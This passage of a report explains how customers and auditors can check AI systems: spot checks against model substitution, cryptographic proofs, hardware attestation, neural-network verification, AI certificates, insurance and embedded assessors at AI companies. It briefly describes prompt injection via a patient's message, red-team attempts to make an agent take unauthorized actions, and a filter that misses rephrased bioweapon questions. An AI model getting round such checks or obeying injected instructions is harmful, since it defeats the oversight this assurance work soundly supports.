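If the provider substitutes a share q of its answers, one random check misses the substitution with probability 1 − q. The chance that k independent checks catch at least one substitution is

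1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

For q = 5 percent and k = 60, this is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent.

| Share of answers substituted | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance of catching it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | about 60 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |

The number of spot checks needed depends on the share, not on the total number of requests, so large customers can check a smaller fraction of their requests. Even with FlashProve's current overhead, proving one request in 1,000 raises the provider's GPU time by less than 10 percent.

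The calculation assumes that the provider sends its answers before it knows which ones the customer will check. FlashProve suits this because the provider can produce a proof long after replying, provided it has kept a complete record. The customer also has to treat a missing proof as a failed one. Otherwise, a provider that had substituted an answer could blame a technical fault.

It also assumes that a substituted answer always fails the check. If the check covers only one output token, a substituted answer often passes, because a cheaper model may well start its reply with the same token as the real one. If the two models agree on the first token 80 percent of the time, a provider that substitutes 5 percent of its answers fails only 1 percent of the checks, and 60 checks catch it with a probability of about 45 percent instead of 95 percent. Checking the whole reply takes no measurably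 longer, so a customer has good reason to insist on it.

Spot checks are useful against a provider that cheats routinely to save money, but they give little protection against an attacker who alters one important answer in a million.

### Trusting a chip instead

Hardware attestation takes much less computation. Some processors can run software in a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When the software starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The customer checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprint with the one she expects. If the software also checks the fingerprint of the model's weights, she has evidence of which model is running. The protection usually slows the model by only a few percent.

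Attestation shows which software the chip loaded, but it doesn't show that each calculation was correct. If the software has a flaw that lets an outsider change its replies, the signature will still be valid. The customer also relies on the manufacturer to have designed the chip well and kept its keys safe. Researchers have broken several such systems by tampering with the machine, and the provider the customer is worried about has physical access to its own machines.

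Another option is for someone else to rerun the request. *AViD Workshop 2026*, FAR.AI's account of a meeting on AI verification, mentions research on this approach. Whoever reruns the request needs the model's weights and a method to distinguish the effects of model substitution from the small differences between honest runs.

| Method | Extra cost to the provider | What the customer has to trust |
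|---|---|---|
| Comparing samples of replies | Answering the test prompts | Her reference copy, and that the provider treats test prompts like any others |
| Zero-knowledge proof | About 70 to 95 times the GPU time for each proved request | The cryptography and the verifier's code |
| Hardware attestation | Usually a few percent | The chip's maker, the software it runs and the physical security of the machine |
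| Running it again | About one extra run for each checked request | Whoever reruns it |

Attestation is the practical choice today for most businesses that already trust the chip's manufacturer. That could change if proofs keep requiring less computation. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, work over the past two years has made it increasingly plausible that real-time proofs for the most advanced models will be possible in the coming years.

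### Proving how a network behaves

Knowing which weights produced an answer is most useful if someone has established how those weights behave. Unlike testing, formal verification can cover a whole range of inputs at once, by proving mathematically that none of them will make the model break a stated rule.

For example, a single unit might compute y = max(0, 2a − b), where a and b can each be anything from 0.9 to 1.1. Since 2a lies between 1.8 and 2.2, 2a − b lies between 1.8 − 1.1 = 0.7 and 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3. This is always positive, so the max has no effect and y equals 2a − b. This proves that y never falls below 0.5 for any of the infinitely many permitted inputs. The claim that y never falls below 0.8 is false, because a = 0.9 and b = 1.1 give y = 0.7.

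Local robustness is a property commonly checked in image classifiers. The user picks one picture and a small number ε, and asks whether the classifier would give the picture the same label if every pixel changed by up to ε. A proof covers every such change, but only for that picture.

Rules about loans can be easier to state. A lender might want proof that raising an applicant's income never lowers her score, or that changing her recorded sex never changes the decision. Both rules compare two runs of the same network, which the standard file format for verification problems could not express until 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of the format that can. Scoring models are also often much smaller than language models, so lenders are among the users with the best chance of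 getting a useful proof. Even with a proof that recorded sex doesn't affect the decision, a model could still infer sex from shopping records.

### Why the bounds become too loose

In a network with several units, simple bounds soon become too wide to be useful. Suppose the example has a second unit that computes max(0, a), and the next layer subtracts that unit's output from y. The first unit's output lies between 0.7 and 1.3, and the second's between 0.9 and 1.1. From these ranges alone, we can conclude only that the difference lies between 0.7 − 1.1 = −0.4 and 1.3 − 0.9 = 0.4.

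But both units use the same a, so the difference is (2a − b) − a, or a − b, which always lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The calculated range is twice as wide because its upper end would require a to be 1.1 in one unit and 0.9 in the other. If the lender needs the difference to stay below 0.3, the rule holds, but this method can't prove it. If each layer doubled the width like this, the range would be about 1,000 times too wide after ten layers.

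Modern verifiers avoid some of this by describing each unit with a formula in terms of the original inputs instead of a pair of numbers. In the example, the formulas are 2a − b and a, and subtracting one from the other gives the exact answer.

The formulas stop being exact when a unit's sum could be either positive or negative. Suppose a unit computes max(0, x) and x lies between −0.2 and 0.2. No straight line matches the output over the whole range, so the verifier bounds it with lines above and below. The tightest line above is 0.5 × (x + 0.2). At x = 0 it gives 0.1, although the true output is 0. Errors like this build up from layer to layer, and larger networks tend to have more such units.

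The verifier can remove the error by splitting the problem into two cases. In one, x is at least zero and the output equals x. In the other, x is at most zero and the output is zero. Both cases are exact, but each split doubles the number of cases, so splitting 30 uncertain units could produce more than a billion. A method called branch and bound reduces the splitting by calculating bounds for each case and splitting another unit only if those bounds don't prove the rule.

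### What current verifiers can handle

Researchers have compared verifiers in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) records that the networks and the rules to verify grew larger and more complex every year, and that companies submitted some of the problems. The 2026 results, presented in Lisbon in July, ranked 13 tools.

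Each problem in the competition consists of a network, a rule and a time limit. The tool can prove that the network follows the rule, find a counterexample or stop without an answer. The time limits for a set of related problems can total at most six hours, so a set of 100 might allow 3.6 minutes for each. The tools run on rented machines with at most one graphics chip, and someone willing to spend more on computing could probably verify more.

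The problems include small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, a malware classifier, text classifiers and several image classifiers. One of the image classifiers, VGG-16, has about 138 million weights. Llama 4 Maverick has nearly 3,000 times as many. The difficulty of a proof depends on both the size of the network and how wide a range of inputs the rule covers. On the same network, a proof may be feasible for small changes to a few pixels of one picture but hopeless for all pictures.

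A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if more than 15 in 16 of its guesses are right. The organizers usually don't know the correct answer. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. A mistaken proof can therefore earn full points if no other tool finds a counterexample. People who rely on a verifier for something important can guard against such mistakes by running a second one that works differently, or by asking for a proof that a separate program can check.

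A subtler problem is that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round as they calculate, and different software may round differently. Before 2026, the organizers accepted counterexamples that broke a rule only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a rule, another could report a violation, and both could count as correct. Now only a counterexample that meets the original conditions exactly can show that another tool's proof is wrong. But Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that even this check depends on how one particular program rounds. A proof that a score stays above 48 offers little reassurance if the lowest possible score is 48.0000001, because a small rounding difference could bring it down to 48 or lower.

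Universities make most of the tools. A team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign develops the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, and publishes its code. The French research institute CEA-List develops the third-placed tool, PyRAT, but keeps its code closed and requires a license. Users have to supply the model's weights, so a lender that bought its model from a vendor may need the vendor's cooperation. Users also have to state the rule they want to check precisely, which may be the hardest part.

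Nobody can write most of what people want from a chatbot as a mathematical statement. "Never give dangerous medical advice" is one example, because no formula separates dangerous advice from safe advice. A second model could judge the replies, but the proof would then show only that the replies passed that model's check, and the check can be wrong.

### Valid proofs and a wrong decision

Suppose a lender uses a small scoring network and pays for both kinds of proof. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the committed weights scored a woman's application. A formal proof shows that, with these weights, more debt never raises a score and the applicant's recorded sex never affects it. The lender then refuses her a loan because her file contains someone else's debt. Both proofs are valid, but the refusal is a mistake. The formal proof guarantees that removing that debt can't lower her score, but neither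 proof would reveal the error in her file.

Sun describes one of Anthropic's ideas for FlashProve, in which a software company proves that a certain model spent at least a million tokens looking for flaws in an update and found none. A customer could be confident that the search took place and that nobody had used a cheaper model. How strongly the result suggests that the update is safe depends on how good the model is at finding flaws. Somebody has to measure that by giving the model software with known flaws and counting how many it finds.

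## Certificates and insurance for organizations that buy AI

Few buyers have the staff to measure how often a model fails. Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent, a language model that can operate other software, to answer patients' messages, book appointments and prepare prescription renewals for a doctor to sign. The vendor rents the underlying model from a larger developer and can't show anyone the weights, so the hospital has to decide mostly from documents. The vendor may offer a certificate for its management, an accountant's report on its security, a certificate for the agent itself and proof of insurance. These cover different things, and the hospital could easily mistake one for another.

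### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certifiers

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organization uses to run its AI work. It requires a vendor to assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people, decide what to do about them, set objectives, keep records, audit itself and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, and the vendor may leave some out if it justifies this in writing.

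A certifier first reads the vendor's documents, then interviews staff and checks records to see whether the vendor does what the documents describe. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

The standard sets no limit on how often an agent may be wrong. Suppose the vendor finds that its agent books the wrong clinic for 4 percent of patients. If the vendor judges this rate acceptable under its own criteria and has a plan to improve it, the certifier may have no grounds to object. A competitor whose agent is wrong for 1 percent of patients would fail if it kept no records. The certificate is still useful, because a company that tracks its mistakes is more likely to fix them. But it doesn't include the 4 percent error rate, which would be more useful to the hospital.

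In many countries anyone can sell certificates, so buyers also need a way to judge the certifier, which accreditation is meant to provide. In Britain the national accreditation body, UKAS, assesses certifiers against another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, partly by watching them carry out audits. In September 2025 seven certifiers, including the British Standards Institution (BSI), were close to UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, and 12 more were applying. The first certifier that ANAB, the US equivalent, accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 was Schellman, an American audit firm.

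The accreditation body checks the certifier, and the certifier checks the vendor's management. Only the vendor has to look closely at what the agent does.

### SOC 2 and AIUC-1

American buyers of software often ask for a SOC 2 report. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm checks a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy. The AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, sets the criteria. A "type 1" report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date, and a "type 2" report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year. The report also lists controls that the customer has to supply. For example, a hospital may be responsible for closing the accounts of staff who leave, so that they can't keep reading patients' messages.

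SOC 2 was not designed for agents. A vendor could have excellent passwords, backups and locks and still sell an agent that follows instructions hidden in a patient's message. AIUC-1 covers this kind of attack, called prompt injection, among other risks.

AIUC-1 is a private standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors (Fortune, 2025). The standard has more than 50 controls on safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and harm to society. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, the first step in an assessment is to define which of a company's agents it will cover, typically those with the highest risk.

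The standard combines paperwork with tests of the agent's behavior. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, gives the example of an agent that might make an unauthorized refund. An auditor would look for evidence that the agent can use only approved tools, that its payments are limited in size or frequency, and that the vendor logs each tool use. A tester would then try to get the agent to take unauthorized actions.

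In this example, human approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental control, meaning it applies only if the vendor selects it. A hospital that wants a doctor to approve every renewal therefore can't assume that a certified agent requires that approval.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The organization's management of AI | Security and related controls at a service company | Controls around a particular agent, and its behavior in tests |
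| Who does the work | A certification body | An accounting firm | An outside auditor for the controls, AIUC for the tests |
| Who oversees them | A national accreditation body, if the certifier is accredited | The AICPA's standards and peer reviews | AIUC |
| How often | Yearly audits, renewal after three years | Usually every year | Yearly audit, tests every quarter |
| Result | Certificate | Report with the accountant's opinion | Certificate, which AIUC issues |

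In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced an offering that combines the last two. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. Combining them helps the hospital because an agent may be secure but unreliable, or the reverse, and neither examination alone would show both. The quarterly tests also suit fast-changing software better than a yearly report does. But the hospital can't count on getting the combined review yet, because the offering is still in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until mid-January.

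The accounting firm KPMG got an AIUC-1 certificate for its aIQ Capture platform. CFO Dive reports that more than 900 technical tests of the platform revealed no critical or major vulnerabilities. Many of the tests were attacks or other scenarios intended to challenge the agent, so the results, like those of red teaming, don't measure how often it fails in ordinary use. They do show that the agent withstood the attacks AIUC tried, which a buyer wouldn't learn from a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate.

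In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser considers the certificate useful evidence but has reservations. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which to certify. Documentation alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society categories. AIUC also has an interest at every step, because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, model versions, tools and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

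### The agent after the hospital installs it

The hospital will connect the agent to its own patient records, write instructions for it and decide what it may do without asking. The vendor may have certified a version that could only read the appointment calendar, and the hospital may let the agent cancel appointments too. Tests of the certified version can't show how often the hospital's version will cancel the wrong appointment.

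AIUC conceded to the Financial Stability Board that a vendor's certificates do not by themselves show that a particular use of AI is properly set up and controlled at the institution that bought it. It recommended an independent review of the installed system wherever the risk is high. AIUC acknowledges that it would profit from more reviews, but its argument is sound and implies that its own product has limited value.

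It also lists changes that should trigger a new check, including those to the model, the instructions, the connected software, the agent's permissions and the kind of people who use it. Quarterly tests won't catch all of these in time. If the vendor updates its agent every month, at least two of the three versions in a quarter go into use without a quarterly test. The hospital can partly address this with a contract that requires the vendor to announce changes in advance and let the hospital stay on the old version while it checks the new one.

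The hospital can also require records of what the agent read, which tools it used, what they returned and who approved the action. AIUC prefers these records to the model's written reasoning, which it says can give false assurance about how an action came about. The hint tests described earlier support that preference. If a patient gets the wrong renewal, a record showing that the agent opened the wrong patient's file is much better evidence than the agent's explanation.

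### Conformity assessment in the European Union

A hospital in the EU will eventually also be able to ask for a declaration that a high-risk AI system meets the requirements of the AI Act. The system's provider, the Act's term for whoever develops it or sells it under their own name, must show this through a conformity assessment before selling it. For most uses listed in Annex III, the provider does the assessment alone. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, and confirms that it designed the system and monitors it as the documentation describes. It then signs the declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. In these cases, the mark doesn't mean that anyone outside the company has examined the system.

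For some systems, the provider needs a notified body, an independent organization designated by a national authority, to do the assessment. Whether the hospital's agent needs one depends on what the vendor intends the agent to do.

| What the agent does | Category | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Books appointments and answers routine questions | Usually not high-risk | Nobody has to |
| Screens applicants for nursing jobs | Annex III, employment | The provider |
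| Infers patients' emotions from their voices | Annex III, biometrics | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonized standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Suggests diagnoses | Medical device | Usually a notified body, under medical device law |

If the vendor added a feature that advised doctors on whether a renewal was safe, the hospital's agent would probably move from the first row to the last.

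A notified body acting under the AI Act can examine the training data. It can also get access to the model and its parameters, but only if it gives reasons and has exhausted other reasonable ways of checking. Yet the lie detection experiments suggest that white-box access to even one hidden layer can help a great deal with some questions.

Harmonized standards turn the Act's general requirements into technical ones. Article 15, for instance, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" without giving a number. Once the European Commission has listed a harmonized standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that providers who follow it meet the requirements the standard covers. These standards are late. ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them, so a vendor with that certificate gets no such presumption.

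The 2026 amendment postponed the duty to carry out these assessments, among others. The hospital can still ask the vendor for its technical documentation, but the AI Act doesn't yet require the vendor to have it ready. Medical device law already applies, so a hospital buying diagnostic software can ask for the notified body's certificate.

### Britain's assurance market

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its government has instead tried to improve the people and companies that check AI systems. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market in 2024. They employed about 12,500 people and contributed £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is the value of what companies produce minus what they spend on supplies and services. The government projects that this contribution will exceed £18.8 billion by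 2035.

The market would have to grow by about 30 percent a year for 11 years to reach the projected total. The projection assumes that the country removes the obstacles to adopting AI, and it comes from a government that wants the industry to grow. The total is also a poor measure of independent checks on AI, because it includes more than the outside assessors, who make up a relatively small part of the market, according to the roadmap.

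The market is large, but the government says the quality of what it offers is unclear. It cites a World Privacy Forum report, according to which as many as 38 percent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. The Forum's examples include SHAP, LIME and the four-fifths rule, which can all mislead people who use them for the wrong purpose.

The government considered three ways to raise quality.

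| Model | Who or what gets the mark | Expected benefit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | Individual assessors | Buyers can see that an assessor has the right skills | Nobody has agreed on the skills, and there is little suitable training |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Different companies do the same job in a similar way | It is slow and expensive, and may fix methods in place before experts agree on them |
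| Accreditation | The assurance company | Buyers can look up competent companies, and other countries may accept their work | There are few standards to judge the companies against |

The roadmap gives the Common Criteria, an older international scheme for the security of computer products, as a discouraging example for process certification. Approval took six months to a year on average, and many companies opted out because of the cost. An AI vendor might replace its model several times in that period.

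The government chose the first model for the near term. In June 2026 it backed the launch of a consortium to start the work, chaired by BCS, the professional body for IT. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the consortium has a year to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills that different assessors need, and list the information assessors need from their clients. Certification of individual assessors would come later, probably starting with auditors. The government also set aside £11 million for new methods of assurance and planned to take the first applications in spring 2026.

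The third task could be the most useful. Assessors told the government that clients often withhold data or documents, sometimes for secrecy and sometimes because they never kept them. An agreed list would make a refusal visible. If auditors normally see a system's test results and the report on this vendor's agent doesn't mention any, the hospital will know to ask why.

None of the three models covers the AI product itself, which the roadmap excludes. If all three succeeded, a British hospital would know much more about the person who assessed the agent, but would still have to ask that person whether the agent works.

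Singapore started from the product instead. In February 2025 its AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organizations that were using generative AI with 16 companies that test AI, to work out good practice on real applications. In its findings, published that May, the Foundation advised deciding which risks matter in the particular setting, not expecting suitable test data to exist already, checking the intermediate steps as well as the final output, and being careful when using language models as judges. The advice about test data would affect the hospital directly, because nobody sells a test set of its patients' messages with the correct responses attached. Staff would have to write one, or an outside tester would be measuring how well the agent works in other settings.

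### Insuring a system nobody can inspect

Insurance can provide assurance because the insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk. If a company that has studied the agent will cover its mistakes cheaply, it presumably expects few of them. techUK says that insurers are starting to consider a company's assurance practices when they decide what to cover. But to set a price an insurer needs two numbers:

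expected yearly loss = (number of claims per year) × (average cost of a claim)

Suppose the hospital's agent handles 100,000 messages a year, one in 20,000 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $40,000. The insurer should expect five claims and a loss of $200,000, and will charge somewhat more than that. It could get these numbers for car accidents from decades of records, but a new agent has no such records. If the only evidence is a test in which 3,000 messages produced no harmful reply, the true rate could still be one in 1,000, which would mean 100 claims and a loss of $4 million. The insurer can charge more to cover the uncertainty, cap what it will pay, ask for more tests, or refuse coverage.

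A second problem is that many customers use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, and each has a 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If the hospitals' failures are independent, a year with more than 20 claims is very unlikely, so the insurer can set aside enough money. If the hospitals share a model and a bad update would make them all fail at once, the expected loss is the same, but on average 99 years out of 100 have no claims and the other costs $1 billion. Testing each hospital's agent separately would not reveal the risk that they all fail together.

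Some insurers have tried to exclude AI from their policies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of the technology. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that point. An underwriter at another insurer, Mosaic, told the paper that large language models were too much of a black box to insure. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

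A hospital should therefore read its own liability policy before the vendor's. With an exclusion as broad as Berkley's, the insurer could refuse to pay for a mistake in which the agent played only a small part, such as a doctor signing a wrong renewal that the agent had prepared.

Other companies sell insurance specifically for AI, in two main forms. One backs a performance warranty. A vendor might promise a hospital that its agent will send at least 95 percent of messages to the right clinic. If the measured rate falls to 90 percent, the vendor compensates the hospital and an insurer reimburses the vendor. Munich Re has insured these warranties since 2018. The insurer has to test the model before agreeing to the threshold, so the hospital benefits from a test it didn't have to run. But the warranty covers only the promised measure. If the agent sends 96 percent of messages to the right clinic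 but misroutes one from a patient having a heart attack, the vendor owes nothing under the warranty.

The other form is liability insurance, which pays when the agent harms someone. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes startups to job seekers, says AIUC's policy covers losses from false statements by the agent, data leaks, intellectual property claims, harmful or defamatory output and mistakes in using tools. AIUC bases the price on its audit. The list doesn't specifically mention injury to patients, which would probably be the hospital's greatest worry, so the hospital would have to ask whether the policy covers it.

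The hospital should also ask who receives the insurance money. A policy that protects the vendor normally pays only if the vendor is liable, and the vendor's contract may make the hospital responsible for anything a doctor signed. Most policies also cap the total paid in a year. If a bad update harms patients at 50 hospitals and the vendor's policy has a $10 million cap, each hospital would get $200,000 on average.

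AIUC's founders argue that selling insurance gives AIUC a reason to certify honestly, since it would lose money on claims against agents it should have failed. This reasonably answers Zeltser's concern about its many roles, but the strength of the incentive depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. Companies that design and sell policies often pass most of the risk on to larger insurers. If AIUC did so, it would keep the fee for every certificate but pay only part of the claims. The incentive would also be weak for harms that seldom lead to claims. For example, if the agent gives slightly worse answers to patients who write poor English, few of them will know.

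### Evidence that certificates help buyers

A hospital buying AI agents wants to know whether certified agents cause fewer problems than uncertified ones. Vendors and certifiers mostly publish counts of tests and controls, which measure the work that went into the certificate.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed an assurance process and then tried to find out whether it works, which is uncommon. They cite an earlier review in which about two-thirds of the available tools for responsible AI offered not even suggestive evidence of being usable or effective. In their process, an outside assessor:

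1. identifies who leads, designs, builds, installs and uses the system, and whom it affects;
2. interviews them about each stage, from the decision to use AI to monitoring after launch, and collects data, code and documents;
3. rates each topic from "lagging" to "industry-leading", once for how the team worked and once for what came of it;
4. writes a report with an overall grade and recommendations.

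The separate ratings in the third step address the weakness of a management certificate. A vendor with thorough records and a 4 percent error rate could get a high rating for its process and a low one for its results. One of the four overall grades means that the assessor had too little access to judge, so a vendor can't pass by withholding documents.

The researchers tried the process on two systems, each at an organization with more than 1,000 employees. They interviewed four employees in the test of a private company's tool for labeling business documents, and seven people in the test of a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance. They also showed the process to six experts. They report early evidence that the process is sound, usable in different organizations and able to find problems specific to each system.

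The evidence is thin, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They ran both pilots themselves, so the pilots don't show whether another assessor would reach the same ratings. They developed the rating scale on the first system, which its owner had already retired, so no recommendation could have improved it. In the housing case they interviewed staff but none of the people who needed housing. The experts judged the process after a ten-minute presentation, without using it. Kim and colleagues write that researchers would have to assign the process at random to some organizations and follow them over time to show that it makes systems better.

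A study of the hospital's question would have to be fairly large. If agents caused a serious incident in a given year at 10 percent of hospitals that use uncertified agents and 5 percent of those that use certified ones, researchers would need more than 200 hospitals in each group before the gap exceeded its margin of error, by the formula given earlier. Without random assignment, they would also have to rule out that the gap exists because careful vendors both seek certificates and build better agents. If that were the explanation, a certificate would still help a buyer choose, but requiring every vendor to get one would not reduce incidents.

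The selection can also go the other way. In the 2000s, the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with TRUSTe's privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The seal was easy to get, and sites that had reason to worry about their reputation gained most from displaying it. AIUC-1 involves much more testing of agents than TRUSTe did of websites, but the same thing could happen with any certificate that nearly every applicant gets, so the hospital should ask each certifier how many applicants it has turned down.

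## Outside assessors inside AI companies, and their independence

The hospital in the previous section bought its agent from a vendor, which rented the underlying model from a larger developer. Much of the evidence about that model's safety never leaves the developer, including internal test results, records of what the model did during training, and the discussions that led to its release. A certificate for the vendor does not cover any of this evidence.

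Developers have good reasons not to publish all of it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Suppose a developer discovers that its filter for questions about biological weapons misses those phrased in a certain way. Publishing enough detail for outsiders to check the finding would also show attackers how to get past the filter, but outsiders couldn't check a bare statement that the filter generally works well.

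Brundage and colleagues add that what companies publish rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether somebody softened or withheld a bad result. They want auditors to examine AI companies' private records and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on, as accountants do for company finances. Outsiders can't compare those conclusions with the evidence, so they have to judge the assessor by what the company let her see and whether she was free to write what she thought of it.

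### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit of a leading developer deserves. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What she examines | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
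| AAL-2 | Less of what the company states | More non-public information, and risks across the whole company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Little | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Not even the company's honesty, since she can rule out any deception large enough to matter | The same full range, with evidence that the company could not have faked | Not yet feasible |

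Suppose a developer states that its staff never use a new model until a safety team has tested it. At the lowest level, an auditor might read the policy and test one model the developer gives her. With more access, she could compare the test dates with the dates staff began using each model, and interview the people involved. But if the company left a model out of its records, she would probably not notice. To rule that out, she would need her own way to account for everything that ran on the company's chips. Nobody can do this yet for a leading developer. The cryptographic proofs described earlier might eventually help, but they are slow and cover only the computations the company chooses to prove.

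The paper's recommendation of AAL-1 and AAL-2 therefore reflects what is possible now, and an audit at either level could miss a determined deception. Its many contributors also include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, which all do this kind of work and would get more of it if developers followed the advice.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one stops being true. An assessor who stays at the company can notice such a change sooner than one who visits once a year.

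### METR at Anthropic and four assessors at OpenAI

An embedded assessor works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such assessors can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to staff directly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded assessment in September 2026, and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that, within days, a letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for the companies to meet.

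By December, both companies had assessors at work or under agreement.

| | METR at Anthropic (announced in October) | Four assessors at OpenAI (announced in November) |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Different for each, in a secure environment at OpenAI |
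| Scope | Risk assessments, including how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | An agreed subject for each, such as OpenAI's tests for deception (Transluce) or model internals (Goodfire) |
| Payment | None, but free use of Anthropic's models | METR accepts no payment from developers |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto a report | OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay |
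| Publication | METR publishes its results and can disclose that Anthropic removed something | The assessors publish independently |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the equipment and workspace. The two arrangements differ mainly in breadth. An assessor with an employee's access can follow up on something unexpected, while one working on an agreed subject may need permission first. But OpenAI's four assessors have different skills, and one may notice what another misses.

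The companies did not offer these terms at once. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But in October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish. The companies worried that assessors would carry secrets to their rivals. One proposal was to have company employees watch the assessors work, and another was to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

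The concern about leaks is reasonable, since an assessor with an employee's access may learn things that a rival would pay a great deal for. But either proposal would make the assessments worse. Staff would speak less freely in an interview if a colleague were watching. Qualified assessors are also scarce, and a ban on working at two companies would prevent the same people from assessing both and comparing them. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies have evidently not applied such a ban to whole organizations.

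Anthropic doesn't give everyone who assesses its models the same terms as METR. It also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), which summarizes the Reuters story, Anthropic acknowledges that it approves new evaluators' reports.

A company's right to approve an assessor's reports makes the favorable ones less informative. Suppose an assessor examines ten models and finds serious problems in four. If the company blocks those four reports, readers see only the six favorable ones, much as they would from an assessor who never found problems. They could tell that reports were missing only if they knew she had examined ten models. Similarly, some New York employers paid for bias audits of their hiring tools and then didn't post the results. A company that wants readers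 to believe its assessors should therefore announce each assessment before anyone knows the result.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's first major report from inside Anthropic was about the speed of the company's research. This matters to people who rely on AI because models that help build their successors could leave less time for safety testing. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with company staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and employees' use of AI.

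METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 5, 2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Calculation | Rate of improvement since October 2025, compared with before |
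|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

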